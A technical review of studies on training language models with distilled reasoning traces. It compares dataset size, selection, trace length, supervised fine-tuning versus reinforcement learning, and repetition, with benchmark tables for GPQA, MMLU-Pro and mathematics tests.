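OpenThoughts3 is mostly mathematics, while NaturalThoughts, the collection Li and colleagues used in their thousand-trace comparison with LIMO, covers thirteen fields. Li and colleagues drew random samples of up to 500,000 NaturalThoughts questions with DeepSeek-R1 traces and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each sample. Their tests included MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 multiple-choice questions across 285 graduate disciplines. These two tests are large enough for differences of one or two points to be meaningful.

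| Training data | Examples | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | SuperGPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 59.4 | 36.9 | 56.2 | 27.2 |
| NaturalThoughts | 1,000 | 57.8 | 37.1 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| NaturalThoughts | 10,000 | 61.3 | 37.6 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| NaturalThoughts | 100,000 | 67.5 | 42.5 | 59.8 | 31.2 |
| NaturalThoughts | 500,000 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 10,000 | 72.3 | 33.9 | 58.2 | 26.2 |
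| OpenThoughts3 | 100,000 | 82.2 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek's distillation data | 800,000 | 89.1 | 46.3 | 56.2 | 29.3 |

More data helped with science when it covered a wide range of subjects. Going from 1,000 to 500,000 NaturalThoughts examples added 11.2 points on GPQA and 5.3 on MMLU-Pro. But returns diminished quickly, since the first thousand examples had added 8.9 points on MMLU-Pro.

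The last row is the clearest evidence that a large dataset can be narrow. The student trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples scored almost 30 points higher than the s1K-1.1 student on MATH500 and 9 points higher on GPQA, but the two scored the same on MMLU-Pro. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek trained its own model with its own settings. Still, the mathematics results alone would greatly overstate the general benefit of the larger dataset.

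Larger student models need less data to reach the same performance. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 1,000 randomly chosen NaturalThoughts examples, and it scored 63.5% on GPQA and 78.0% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 65.2% and 78.5%. Training Llama on 100,000 NaturalThoughts examples raised its scores to 67.6% and 78.9%. Similarly, among the 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and DeepSeek's student scored about the same in science.

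These experiments vary the length of training as well as the number of examples. The student models trained on a thousand traces went through them ten times, for roughly a hundred weight updates, while those trained on 100,000 traces had several thousand updates. Some of the benefit attributed to more data could come from longer training. Researchers tested this possibility directly in 2026.

Li and colleagues also compared random samples with selected ones. At 10,000 examples, their best selection method kept questions that DeepSeek-R1 and an ordinary Llama model answered differently, a sign that the question is hard. A model trained on this selection scored 39.7% on GPQA and 59.1% on MMLU-Pro, against 37.6% and 57.8% for a random sample of the same size. Another method favoured traces with a moderate variety of strategies, such as checking a result or backing up from a dead end. At 500,000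 examples, it beat random sampling by 0.3 points on GPQA and 0.4 on MMLU-Pro.

Selection therefore added a point or two at best, and less as the dataset grew. A random sample ten times as large beat every selected set of 10,000 on all four tests. Some plausible selection methods lowered the GPQA score. Sampling equally from every field reduced it to 32.7%, and choosing the questions most similar to LIMO's reduced it to 35.3% while raising the mathematics score. LIMO argued that careful selection makes large datasets unnecessary, but these results support that at most for mathematics, and only when the alternative is a small random set.

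Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, also found that adding useful material beat filtering. Their benchmark, DC-CoT, compares ways of preparing a teacher model's worked solutions. The teacher here was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which doesn't write long traces. A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on the plain solutions averaged 41.8% across seven tests of text reasoning. Keeping only correct solutions gave 44.7%, and "reverse thinking", in which the teacher also writes and solves an inverted version of each problem, gave 66.5%. For the problem "Ann has 3 apples and buys 4; how many has she now?", the inverted version would ask how many she had before buying 4 if she now has 7.

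One of the seven tests, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions. When prompted to reason step by step, the student scored 67.4% before any training, 55.6% after training on plain solutions and 82.2% after training with reverse thinking. Training on worked solutions can thus make a student worse at science, depending on the form of the solutions. These results need caution because the testing conditions in DC-CoT may have understated the model's ability. The same untrained model scored only 12% on the MATH collection, while Li and colleagues measured 49% on MATH500 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

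### Whether science needs long traces

The larger distilled datasets so far were all built on the assumption that long traces are worth the extra compute. The evidence for this is weaker in science than in mathematics. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, whose traces averaged 11,600 tokens, and removed those longer than 4,096 tokens. The AIME24 score fell from 34.0% to 18.3%, while the GPQA score fell only from 45.6% to 42.6%. A stricter limit of 2,048 tokens lowered the GPQA score sharply, to 32.3%, but it also removed much of the dataset.

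Li and colleagues went further and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama only on 10,000 of DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the short explanations written after the trace. It scored 34.0% on GPQA, compared with 29.0% before training and 37.6% for the student trained on full traces. Training on answers alone therefore produced more than half of the gain from full traces. The answer-only student also used 321 tokens per question instead of 8,741. Short expert explanations may teach a useful way of working, or they may mainly teach the answer format.

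### MegaScience and the case against plain distillation

In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) built a dataset of 1.25 million examples on the assumption that short, reliable explanations are better than long traces. They work in the same laboratory as the developers of LIMO, which has only 817 examples. They call the usual practice of prompting a model such as DeepSeek-R1 for long solutions "superficial". They object that the traces often overthink easy questions, that small student models struggle to learn from them, and that the answers have no reliable source outside the model.

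Fan and colleagues instead started with 12,800 university textbooks. A language model extracted questions and answers from the text, and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in long reasoning, filled in missing steps while consulting the original passage. This produced 651,840 questions in seven disciplines: physics, biology, chemistry, medicine, computer science, mathematics and economics. Almost two thirds are mathematics, because textbooks in other subjects contain far fewer worked problems. Biology, chemistry and physics together make up 19%. The researchers then added questions from two existing datasets, with new solutions by DeepSeek-V3. Responses average 721 tokens.

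Qwen2.5-7B was trained on MegaScience and on several alternatives. The last column gives scores on SciBench, a set of scientific calculations in which the student model must give both the number and the unit.

| Training data | Type of solution | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | SciBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own chat training | Various | 31.3 | 56.2 | 43.0 |
| SCP-116K | DeepSeek-R1 traces | 29.8 | 57.8 | 28.6 |
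| Nemotron-Science | DeepSeek-R1 traces | 29.3 | 62.9 | 23.4 |
| The textbook questions alone | Short explanations | 34.3 | 55.5 | 44.1 |
| MegaScience | Short explanations | 36.4 | 59.2 | 48.8 |

Nemotron-Science had the best MMLU-Pro score and the worst SciBench score, which Fan and colleagues attribute to its multiple-choice questions. A student model can become good at choosing among options without becoming good at calculating an answer, so GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores alone can be misleading.

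The table does not establish that long traces are a poor way to learn science. Li and colleagues reached 41.8% on GPQA with 10,000 random R1 traces and the chat version of the same Qwen model, more than five points above MegaScience's 36.4%. The questions, the training settings, the limit on response length or something else must therefore account for part of the poor results with R1 traces. Fan and colleagues' closest test of distillation used 55,000 hard textbook questions but did not include R1's long traces. Training on solutions that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from scratch gave an overall average of 58.28%, and training on answers that it had refined from the textbooks gave 58.33%, so the textbook passages made almost no difference.

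Fan and colleagues' search for leaked test questions is more persuasive because it looks for paraphrases. Most datasets, including s1K, are checked by matching runs of words, which misses them. For each training question, Fan and colleagues found the five most similar test questions and asked a language model whether any was a paraphrase. This flagged 164,000 questions in Nemotron-Science, 19,000 in SCP-116K and 66,000 in NaturalReasoning, the source of NaturalThoughts' questions. Removing them lowered average scores on general science tests by 1.9 points for SCP-116K and 0.6 for Nemotron-Science. The average for NaturalReasoning rose slightly, so leakage probably does not explain the gains with NaturalThoughts.

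Fan and colleagues also report that MegaScience helps larger models more. They compared each student with the official chat model built from the same base. Averaged over all tests, the Qwen2.5 student scored 3.0 points lower than the official model at 1.5 billion parameters, about the same at 3 billion and 2.2 points higher at 7 billion. In the newer Qwen3 family, the student's advantage was 1.0 point at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.4 at 4 billion and 3.2 at 30 billion. This agrees with other evidence that very small students benefit less. But these differences also depend on how well Alibaba trained its own Qwen models, which may vary by size, and the Qwen3 models ran with their long reasoning switched off.

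Llama 3.1 8B trained on MegaScience averaged 34.0% on general science tests, against 24.4% for Meta's chat model, but 53.3% in mathematics, against 61.5%. Most of the textbook questions were mathematical, so a lack of mathematics in the training data doesn't explain the lower score. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can learn from university mathematics.

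## The audit that found poor transfer from mathematics, July 2025

Mathematics tests cannot show whether training on mathematics helps or harms a model's other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (July 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science, programming, planning and everyday instructions. They concluded that most models that do well in mathematics fail to transfer their gains to other areas, and that gains from reinforcement learning transfer better than gains from supervised fine-tuning.

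In the paper's tests, SFT transferred to science much better than that conclusion suggests. On GPQA Diamond, a student fine-tuned only on mathematics traces gained 13 points, and one trained with RL on the same problems gained 15. The large differences between the two methods were in programming and instruction following.

### The earlier claim that SFT memorises

Many researchers already expected SFT to generalise badly, largely because of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a study from January 2025. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks and then changed the rules of those tasks.

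The first task is a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24, using each once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. For example, adding a king, a nine, a three and a two makes 24 under the training rule but 27 under the test rule, so the model must find another combination, such as (13 − 9) × 3 × 2. In the second task, the model navigates city streets. It learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left".

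The table gives success rates (%) under the changed rules. For navigation, the rate is per step.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the model worse in every case, and RL made it better. The model probably fell from 80.8% to 1.3% because it kept giving answers like "north" when only "left" and "right" were valid, not because it could no longer navigate. Such answers would fail almost every step. Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed a first round of SFT to teach the model to answer in a stable format.

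These experiments have little bearing on s1 or LIMO. The SFT examples contained no long reasoning traces, so the student had no examples of checking and correcting to learn from. The tests also changed one rule within a task, which is different from moving from algebra to chemistry.

### The survey of existing models

Huan and colleagues sorted twelve tests into three groups. The mathematics group has AIME24, AIME25, MATH500 and the English mathematics problems of OlympiadBench. The "other reasoning" group has the only two science tests, GPQA Diamond and HeadQA (exam questions for healthcare specialists), along with LiveCodeBench (programming) and ACPBench (planning). The "non-reasoning" group has CoQA (questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), HaluEval (telling facts from fabrications) and IFEval (over 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check).

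To summarise the results, they defined a Transferability Index. For each test *b*, they divided the change in a model's score *s* by the base model's score, and then averaged these relative changes within each group *g*:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{s_b^{\text{model}} - s_b^{\text{base}}}{s_b^{\text{base}}}$$

The index for other reasoning is that group's average as a percentage of the average for mathematics:

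$$TI_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

The index for non-reasoning tasks has the same form. A score of 100 means that a model improved by the same proportion outside mathematics as in it, and a negative score means that it became worse outside mathematics.

LIMO's four mathematics scores, for example, rose by 240%, 175%, 8% and 40% relative to the base model, an average gain of 116%. In the second group, GPQA rose by 54%, programming by 20% and planning by 8%, while HeadQA fell by 4%, for an average gain of 19%. The resulting index of 16.8 suggests weak transfer, even though LIMO's GPQA score rose from 40.4% to 62.3%. The index is low mainly because the base model had solved so few AIME problems that its score there could more than triple.

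The table compares the index with the GPQA scores for six of the models. SimpleRL and DAPO are models trained with RL.

| Model | Method | Index, other reasoning | Index, non-reasoning | GPQA before (%) | GPQA after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO, 32B | SFT | 16.8 | −6.7 | 40.4 | 62.3 |
| s1.1, 32B | SFT | 13.4 | −36.8 | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| s1.1, 7B | SFT | −25.3 | −166.3 | 23.4 | 41.4 |
| SimpleRL, 7B | RL | 10.0 | 11.4 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
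| SimpleRL, 14B | RL | 59.9 | 76.6 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| DAPO, 32B | RL | 15.8 | −6.8 | 33.8 | 52.5 |

The index poorly predicts how a model's science score changes. SimpleRL-14B has the highest index for other reasoning among the six RL models, but its GPQA score fell by ten points, while the smaller s1.1 gained 18 points despite a negative index. All nine SFT models for which Huan and colleagues calculated an index scored higher on GPQA than their base models, while two of the six RL models scored lower.

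Some of these gains are too large, because formatting failures probably lowered the base scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base for the smaller s1.1, scored 23.4%, which is slightly worse than guessing, while Li and colleagues at Meta had measured about 34% for the same model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 40.4%, eight or nine points below what the s1 and LIMO teams found. With the s1 team's 49.0% as the base score, LIMO's gain in this survey is 13 points, or 2.7 standard errors.

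LIMO's developers had reported that the model scored 66.7% on GPQA Diamond, and OpenThoughts had reported 58.1% for it. This third measurement, averaged over three sampled attempts per question, falls between them, so it is still useful confirmation. Most of the other SFT models in the survey, including s1.1, had some science in their training data, so LIMO is the clearest case of transfer from mathematics.

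The GPQA score listed for OpenThinker3-7B looks wrong. It is 66.8%, identical to the score for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 13 points above the figure that OpenThinker3's developers reported.

### The same problems for SFT and RL

The surveyed models differ in base model, data and training, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the method. Huan and colleagues therefore trained their own students from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no chat training, on 47,000 mathematics problems. This dataset is medium-sized, almost fifty times as large as s1K.

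For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those with correct answers. They trained one student on solutions with long traces and another on solutions without them. For RL, a third student made sixteen attempts at each problem, and the training method, GRPO, raised the probability of attempts that did better than the average for that problem.

| Test | Base model (%) | SFT, long traces (%) | SFT, no long traces (%) | RL (%) |
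|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME25 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
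| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods transferred to GPQA Diamond. Long traces raised the score by 13.3 points, or about 2.7 standard errors when calculated from the averages. RL's advantage over SFT was 1.8 points, or fewer than four questions, well within the noise. The training data contained no science, so this is strict transfer. The base model was newer than the one used for s1 and LIMO.

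Part of the gain may come from the answer format, since the base model had never learned to answer like a chatbot. The student trained without long traces also had plenty of practice in finishing a problem and stating an answer, and its gain of 6.1 points is a rough estimate of that effect. The long traces added another 7.2 points, or about 14 questions. This is a more cautious estimate of what the reasoning contributed than the total gain, but it is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

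HeadQA, the other science test, gave the opposite result. The long-trace student lost 2.8 points and the RL student gained 2.6. Its questions cover medicine, nursing, pharmacology, psychology, biology and chemistry, so it should depend more on remembered facts than GPQA does. But HeadQA scores don't seem to reflect better reasoning. Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B scored 65.0% on GPQA with long reasoning switched on and only 35.2% on HeadQA, less than the untrained base model.

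### Recalculating the index

For other reasoning, Huan and colleagues reported an index of 68.6 for their long-trace SFT student and 79.6 for their RL student. Applying their formula to the scores in the table above gives different numbers, with the SFT student's index higher than the RL student's.

| Test | Relative change, SFT with long traces (%) | Relative change, RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | +31 | +35 |
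| LiveCodeBench | −26 | +37 |
| ACPBench | +541 | +511 |
| HeadQA | −7 | +7 |
| Average of these four | +135 | +148 |
| Average of the mathematics tests | +157 | +176 |
| Index | 86 | 84 |

The cause of the discrepancy is unclear. It is not a misreading of the definition, because the same formula reproduces the published indices for LIMO and s1.1.

More important, a single test, ACPBench, determines both results. The base model scored 10.7% on it, less than random guessing should give on a multiple-choice test, so it had probably failed to give its answers in the required form. Any student that learned to pick an option would improve about sixfold. Without ACPBench, the index falls to −0.5 for SFT and 15 for RL. This again supports the conclusion that RL transfers better, but most of the remaining gap comes from LiveCodeBench. On GPQA alone, the index is 20 for both students.

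An index built this way combines very different outcomes. Dividing by the base score gives the most weight to tests where the base model scored lowest, often because of format. The GPQA scores themselves are a better guide to whether mathematics traces help with physics and chemistry, and the two methods are indistinguishable on them.

### How much the SFT students forgot

The SFT students' losses outside science look severe. The long-trace student's score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval and from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning "catastrophic forgetting".

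Some of these losses, however, come from writing long traces and not from lost ability. Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B can answer with or without a trace. With long reasoning off, it scored 90.5% on IFEval and 70.7% on HaluEval. With it on, it scored 42.9% and 5.5%, almost the same as the SFT student. Its parameters are identical in both modes, so lost ability cannot explain the drop. The text of the trace may have broken the formatting rules that IFEval checks, or the model may have run out of space before it answered. On HaluEval, choosing at random between "fact" and "fabrication" should give about 50%, so the student's score of 2.3% means that it hardly ever gave an answer the test could read.

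Long traces can't be the whole explanation, because the student trained without them did just as badly on IFEval and HaluEval. But on MC-TACO, that student kept nearly all of its score, while the long-trace student lost almost 30 points.

Greedy decoding probably worsened the results, because it can make distilled students repeat themselves endlessly. Huan and colleagues used it, with a single attempt per question, for OlympiadBench, ACPBench, HeadQA, CoQA, HaluEval and IFEval. As in LIMO's comparison with OpenThoughts, the sampled and greedy results conflict. The long-trace student's AIME24 score, averaged over ten sampled attempts, quadrupled, but its greedy score on OlympiadBench, which has similar problems, fell.

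In one published example of this fault, the models had to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The RL student repeated the request and wrote a polite email, but left out the brackets. The SFT student started planning the email, questioned what should come first, repeated its reasoning for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. For the user, the result is the same whether the model had lost the ability to write an email or had only failed to stop reasoning.

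The LiveCodeBench results are the best evidence that SFT did real harm. Both SFT students lost 6 to 8 points, while the RL student gained 11. Greedy decoding did not cause the losses, because the team sampled three attempts per problem. Long reasoning traces do not prevent a good result either, since Qwen3-14B scored 81.0% with long reasoning on. Formatting may still be partly responsible, as it probably was in Guha and colleagues' mixtures of science and programming data, and the audit used only one programming test.

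Training on a small trace dataset need not cause much forgetting either. LIMO scored 75.9% on IFEval, against 79.1% for its base model, and 71.2% on HaluEval, against 77.5%. The s1.1 model, trained from the same base model on about as many examples, dropped to 52.8% and 50.8%. The audit did not examine why the two differ.

### Two measurements of how far the models moved

To explain the difference between SFT and RL, Huan and colleagues measured how much each method had changed the model. They first examined its internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes from a text. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists vary most, then calculated how far the model's average position along those directions had shifted after training.

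On mathematics questions, the RL student moved 8.5 units and the long-trace SFT student moved 19.2. On other reasoning questions, they moved 3.5 and 6.7. These distances fit the idea that RL makes smaller changes, but they match forgetting poorly. On non-reasoning tasks, the SFT student's scores collapsed and the RL student's did not, yet the two students moved almost equally far, 38.2 and 36.9 units. The student without long traces moved about three times as far, 113.7 units, but lost less on CoQA and MC-TACO than the long-trace student. LIMO and the larger s1.1 also moved equally far on these tasks, 7.5 units each, although s1.1 lost much more.

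The second measurement compares the models' predictions of the next token. If *p* is the fine-tuned model's probability for each possible token *w* and *q* is the base model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Suppose the base model gives two words equal chances. If training shifts the odds to 70:30, the divergence is 0.08; at 90:10, it is 0.37. These are close to the averages the team found on MATH500: 0.084 for the RL student and 0.372 for the SFT student without long traces. On IFEval, the averages were 0.019 and 0.283, so RL on mathematics had barely changed the model's predictions on everyday instructions.

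The team also checked how high the base model would have ranked each token that a trained student wrote. The average shift in rank was about 1 place for the RL student and 10.6 places for the SFT student without long traces.

An algebra puzzle about the weights of "treeks", "squigs" and "goolees" illustrates the change. Ten treeks weigh as much as three squigs and a goolee, and two treeks and a goolee weigh as much as a squig, so a squig weighs as much as three treeks. Only 15 tokens had shifted in rank in the RL student's short solution, compared with 390 in the SFT student's, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". The SFT student reached the right answer, then looked for a mistake and derived the same result several more times. The raw counts exaggerate the contrast because a longer response contains more tokens that could shift, but they do show a style of checking that continued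 after the problem was solved.

### Training on a model's own attempts

In the version of the audit published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Huan and colleagues still find that RL transferred better than SFT, but they now attribute the advantage to on-policy training, in which a model learns from responses it wrote itself. RL is on-policy by design, while distillation is off-policy because the teacher wrote the text. According to the new version, on-policy training helps whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

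One reason to expect this is that a model's own attempts, unlike a teacher's text, contain few tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Training on those attempts therefore mostly adjusts the balance among things the model already does.

*RL's Razor* (2025) tested the idea by separating RL's use of the model's own attempts from its use of wrong answers as examples to avoid. It compared two on-policy methods with two that learned from fixed outside examples. In each pair, one method used wrong answers and the other did not. Both on-policy methods reached the same performance on the new task with much smaller KL divergence from the base model. Learning from wrong answers made no such difference. The study also found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting under both SFT and RL.

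The second finding is less secure. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting on other tasks, across models, methods and datasets. Divergence therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting (r² = 0.27). The same study supports the main point about on-policy data, since SFT on traces produced during RL caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

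The audit's controlled comparison also gave RL much more text to learn from. Both methods went through the 47,000 problems about one and a half times. SFT used one solution per problem, about 70,000 counting repeats, while RL used sixteen new attempts per problem on each pass, more than 1.1 million in total. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a 2026 reply to the older claim, found that SFT generalised much better when given as many correct solutions as RL, and as well as RL when given the same total number of attempts. Larger sets included more unusual methods, which seemed to carry over best to new tasks.

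RL does not guarantee transfer either. Hu et al. (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained models with RL on single subjects and found that the gains carried over inconsistently to other subjects and could vanish in those that required a different pattern of reasoning. SimpleRL-14B's ten-point drop on GPQA is consistent with that finding.

The audit therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline. With this base model and these settings, RL on mathematics preserved programming and instruction following much better than SFT on a teacher's traces. The audit does not show that SFT on mathematics fails to help with science, because GPQA scores rose almost equally under both methods. The settings may also have put SFT at a disadvantage. Its learning rate was fifty times RL's, and its training may have stopped too early, after one and a half epochs. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning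 SFT*, a 2026 study with longer training, scores outside mathematics first fell and then recovered.

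## Longer training, trace structure and stronger base models, early 2026

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory asked why fine-tuning on mathematics traces had seemed to transfer poorly. They varied the training length, the content of the training text and the base model. In their main experiment, a student model trained only on mathematics gained about 20 points on GPQA Diamond.

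Their standard dataset has 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct trace from Qwen3-32B. That is about twenty times as many examples as s1K, although one experiment used only 2,500. Most of their student models started from Qwen3-14B-Base, the model Huan and colleagues had used in the audit.

### The dip and the recovery

After one epoch, the results were similar to the audit's main finding. The AIME24 score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but the GPQA score was 44.6%, about the same as the base model's, and the IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With one-fifth of the learning rate, the scores outside mathematics were even worse.

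Ren and colleagues then trained the student for eight epochs and tested it along the way. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds. Each update used 256 examples, and each epoch took 80 updates.

| Updates | AIME24 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) | Average GPQA response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
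| 20 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

The scores outside mathematics fell sharply, recovered, and finished above the base model's. The paper gives the base model's GPQA score as 41.8% in some places and 44.1% in another, so the gain is between 19 and 22 points. Even the smaller gain is almost four standard errors. The final GPQA scores of the three runs had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so differences between random seeds cannot explain the gain.

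The dip seems to have occurred largely because responses didn't finish. After 20 updates, GPQA responses averaged 23,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so perhaps half or more were cut off before reaching an answer. The student had learned to write long responses before it learned to end them. On one geometry problem, after 40 updates, it derived an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued until it reached the limit. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic slip on the same problem, solved the problem a second way, got a different result, and traced the discrepancy to the faulty step.

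The final gain needs a different explanation, because the base model answered in about 1,000 tokens and had no trouble finishing.

A student trained on 20,480 programming traces from OpenThoughts3 reached 62.5% on GPQA, almost the same as with mathematics traces. When IBM's Granite-4.1-8B was trained on the mathematics traces, its score fell from 31.6% to 9.6% and then rose to 50.2%. Google's Gemma 3 27B also ended at about 50%, but its base score was 8.2%, far below what guessing would achieve, so much of its gain must come from learning to give an answer in the required form.

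The recovery on IFEval suggests that some of the forgetting in the audit was temporary. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Ren and colleagues removed the trace before checking whether a response followed the instructions, and the audit may not have removed it.

Longer training eventually lowers scores, but only under aggressive settings. After sixteen epochs with the usual gradual reduction of the learning rate, the GPQA score was 63.3%. When the team doubled the learning rate and kept it constant, the GPQA score peaked at 58.1% and ended at 49.7%. Even the AIME24 score fell, from 56.7% to 37.0%.

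### Repeating examples or adding new ones

The most relevant experiment for small datasets separates the number of examples from the amount of training. Ren and colleagues trained three student models from Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 updates each.

| Examples | Epochs | Examples per update | AIME24 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 73.6 |
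| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 70.5 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 74.4 |

The first two students processed the same total number of traces, but training eight times on 2,500 examples gave a GPQA score 13.1 points higher than training once on 20,000, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. The third student processed eight times as much text as either of the others but answered only seven more GPQA questions correctly than the first, which is within the noise.

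The student improved substantially only when it saw the same traces again, and the extra updates that come with repetition don't alone explain the gain. In the main run, the student scored 46.1% on GPQA after one pass through the 20,480 examples in 80 large updates. It scored 46.8% when the same pass was divided into 640 small updates.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had found the same effect in February with much more extreme ratios. They used between 200 and 51,200 traces about mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation, and updated the model after every example. Each student in the table had 51,200 updates. The scores are GPQA averages over four attempts per question.

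| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 11.5 | 21.6 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 20.2 | 35.6 | 29.7 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 39.3 |

In the most striking case, Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher on each of AIME24, AIME25 and GPQA after training on 400 examples repeated 128 times than after training on 51,200 examples seen once. By the end of the 128 epochs, it had memorised its training text and could predict every token. Its average score levelled off once memorisation was nearly complete but did not fall, although such memorisation is usually a sign of harmful overfitting in machine learning. The average score of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and had dropped to 12.4% after 128.

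The single-epoch scores on GPQA are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many responses contained no answer. A breakdown for Olmo3-7B confirms this. After one epoch, 31% of GPQA responses ended before the 30,000-token limit, compared with 62% after four epochs and 99% after sixteen. Of the responses that ended, 43.0%, 45.7% and 40.6% were correct, respectively. The overall scores in this breakdown are two to eight points higher than those in the table, and the paper does not explain why.

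Repetition therefore taught Olmo3-7B to finish its answers, but there is no direct sign that it taught the model to reason better about science. Those figures could still hide some improvement, because the questions the single-epoch student finished were probably the easier ones, while the sixteen-epoch student finished nearly all the questions with about the same accuracy. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already had.

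Unfinished answers may also explain some of the 13-point difference between 2,500 and 20,000 examples. After one epoch of the main run, GPQA responses were still almost twice as long as at the end.

Adding different examples can still help once each is repeated enough. In a second set of experiments, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics traces for sixteen epochs. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 raised the average over the three tests from 26.1% to 35.5%. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, the average stayed at about 21%.

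They also compared training on the larger teacher's traces that reached right answers with training on those that reached wrong ones. After sixteen epochs on 400 traces, the student trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, and the student trained on right answers scored 23.4%. The gap could be due to chance, but as in s1, wrong answers did no visible harm. One possible reason is that the wrong answers came from harder problems.

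These results help explain the early small-data studies. The s1 team trained for five epochs and the LIMO team for fifteen, while models often train on large datasets for only one or two. A comparison between a thousand examples and a hundred thousand can thus favour the smaller set because the student saw each example more often.

### Traces with the search removed

Ren and colleagues next kept the training schedule fixed and changed the training text. Each Qwen3-32B response contains a long trace, in which the model tries ideas and checks them, and a tidy step-by-step solution. One student trained on both parts and another only on the tidy solutions. A third trained on human-written solutions to the same problems from NuminaMath. These solutions are usually short and sometimes miss steps. A fourth trained on traces from an arithmetic game called Countdown. All four started from Qwen3-14B-Base.

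| Training data | MATH500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
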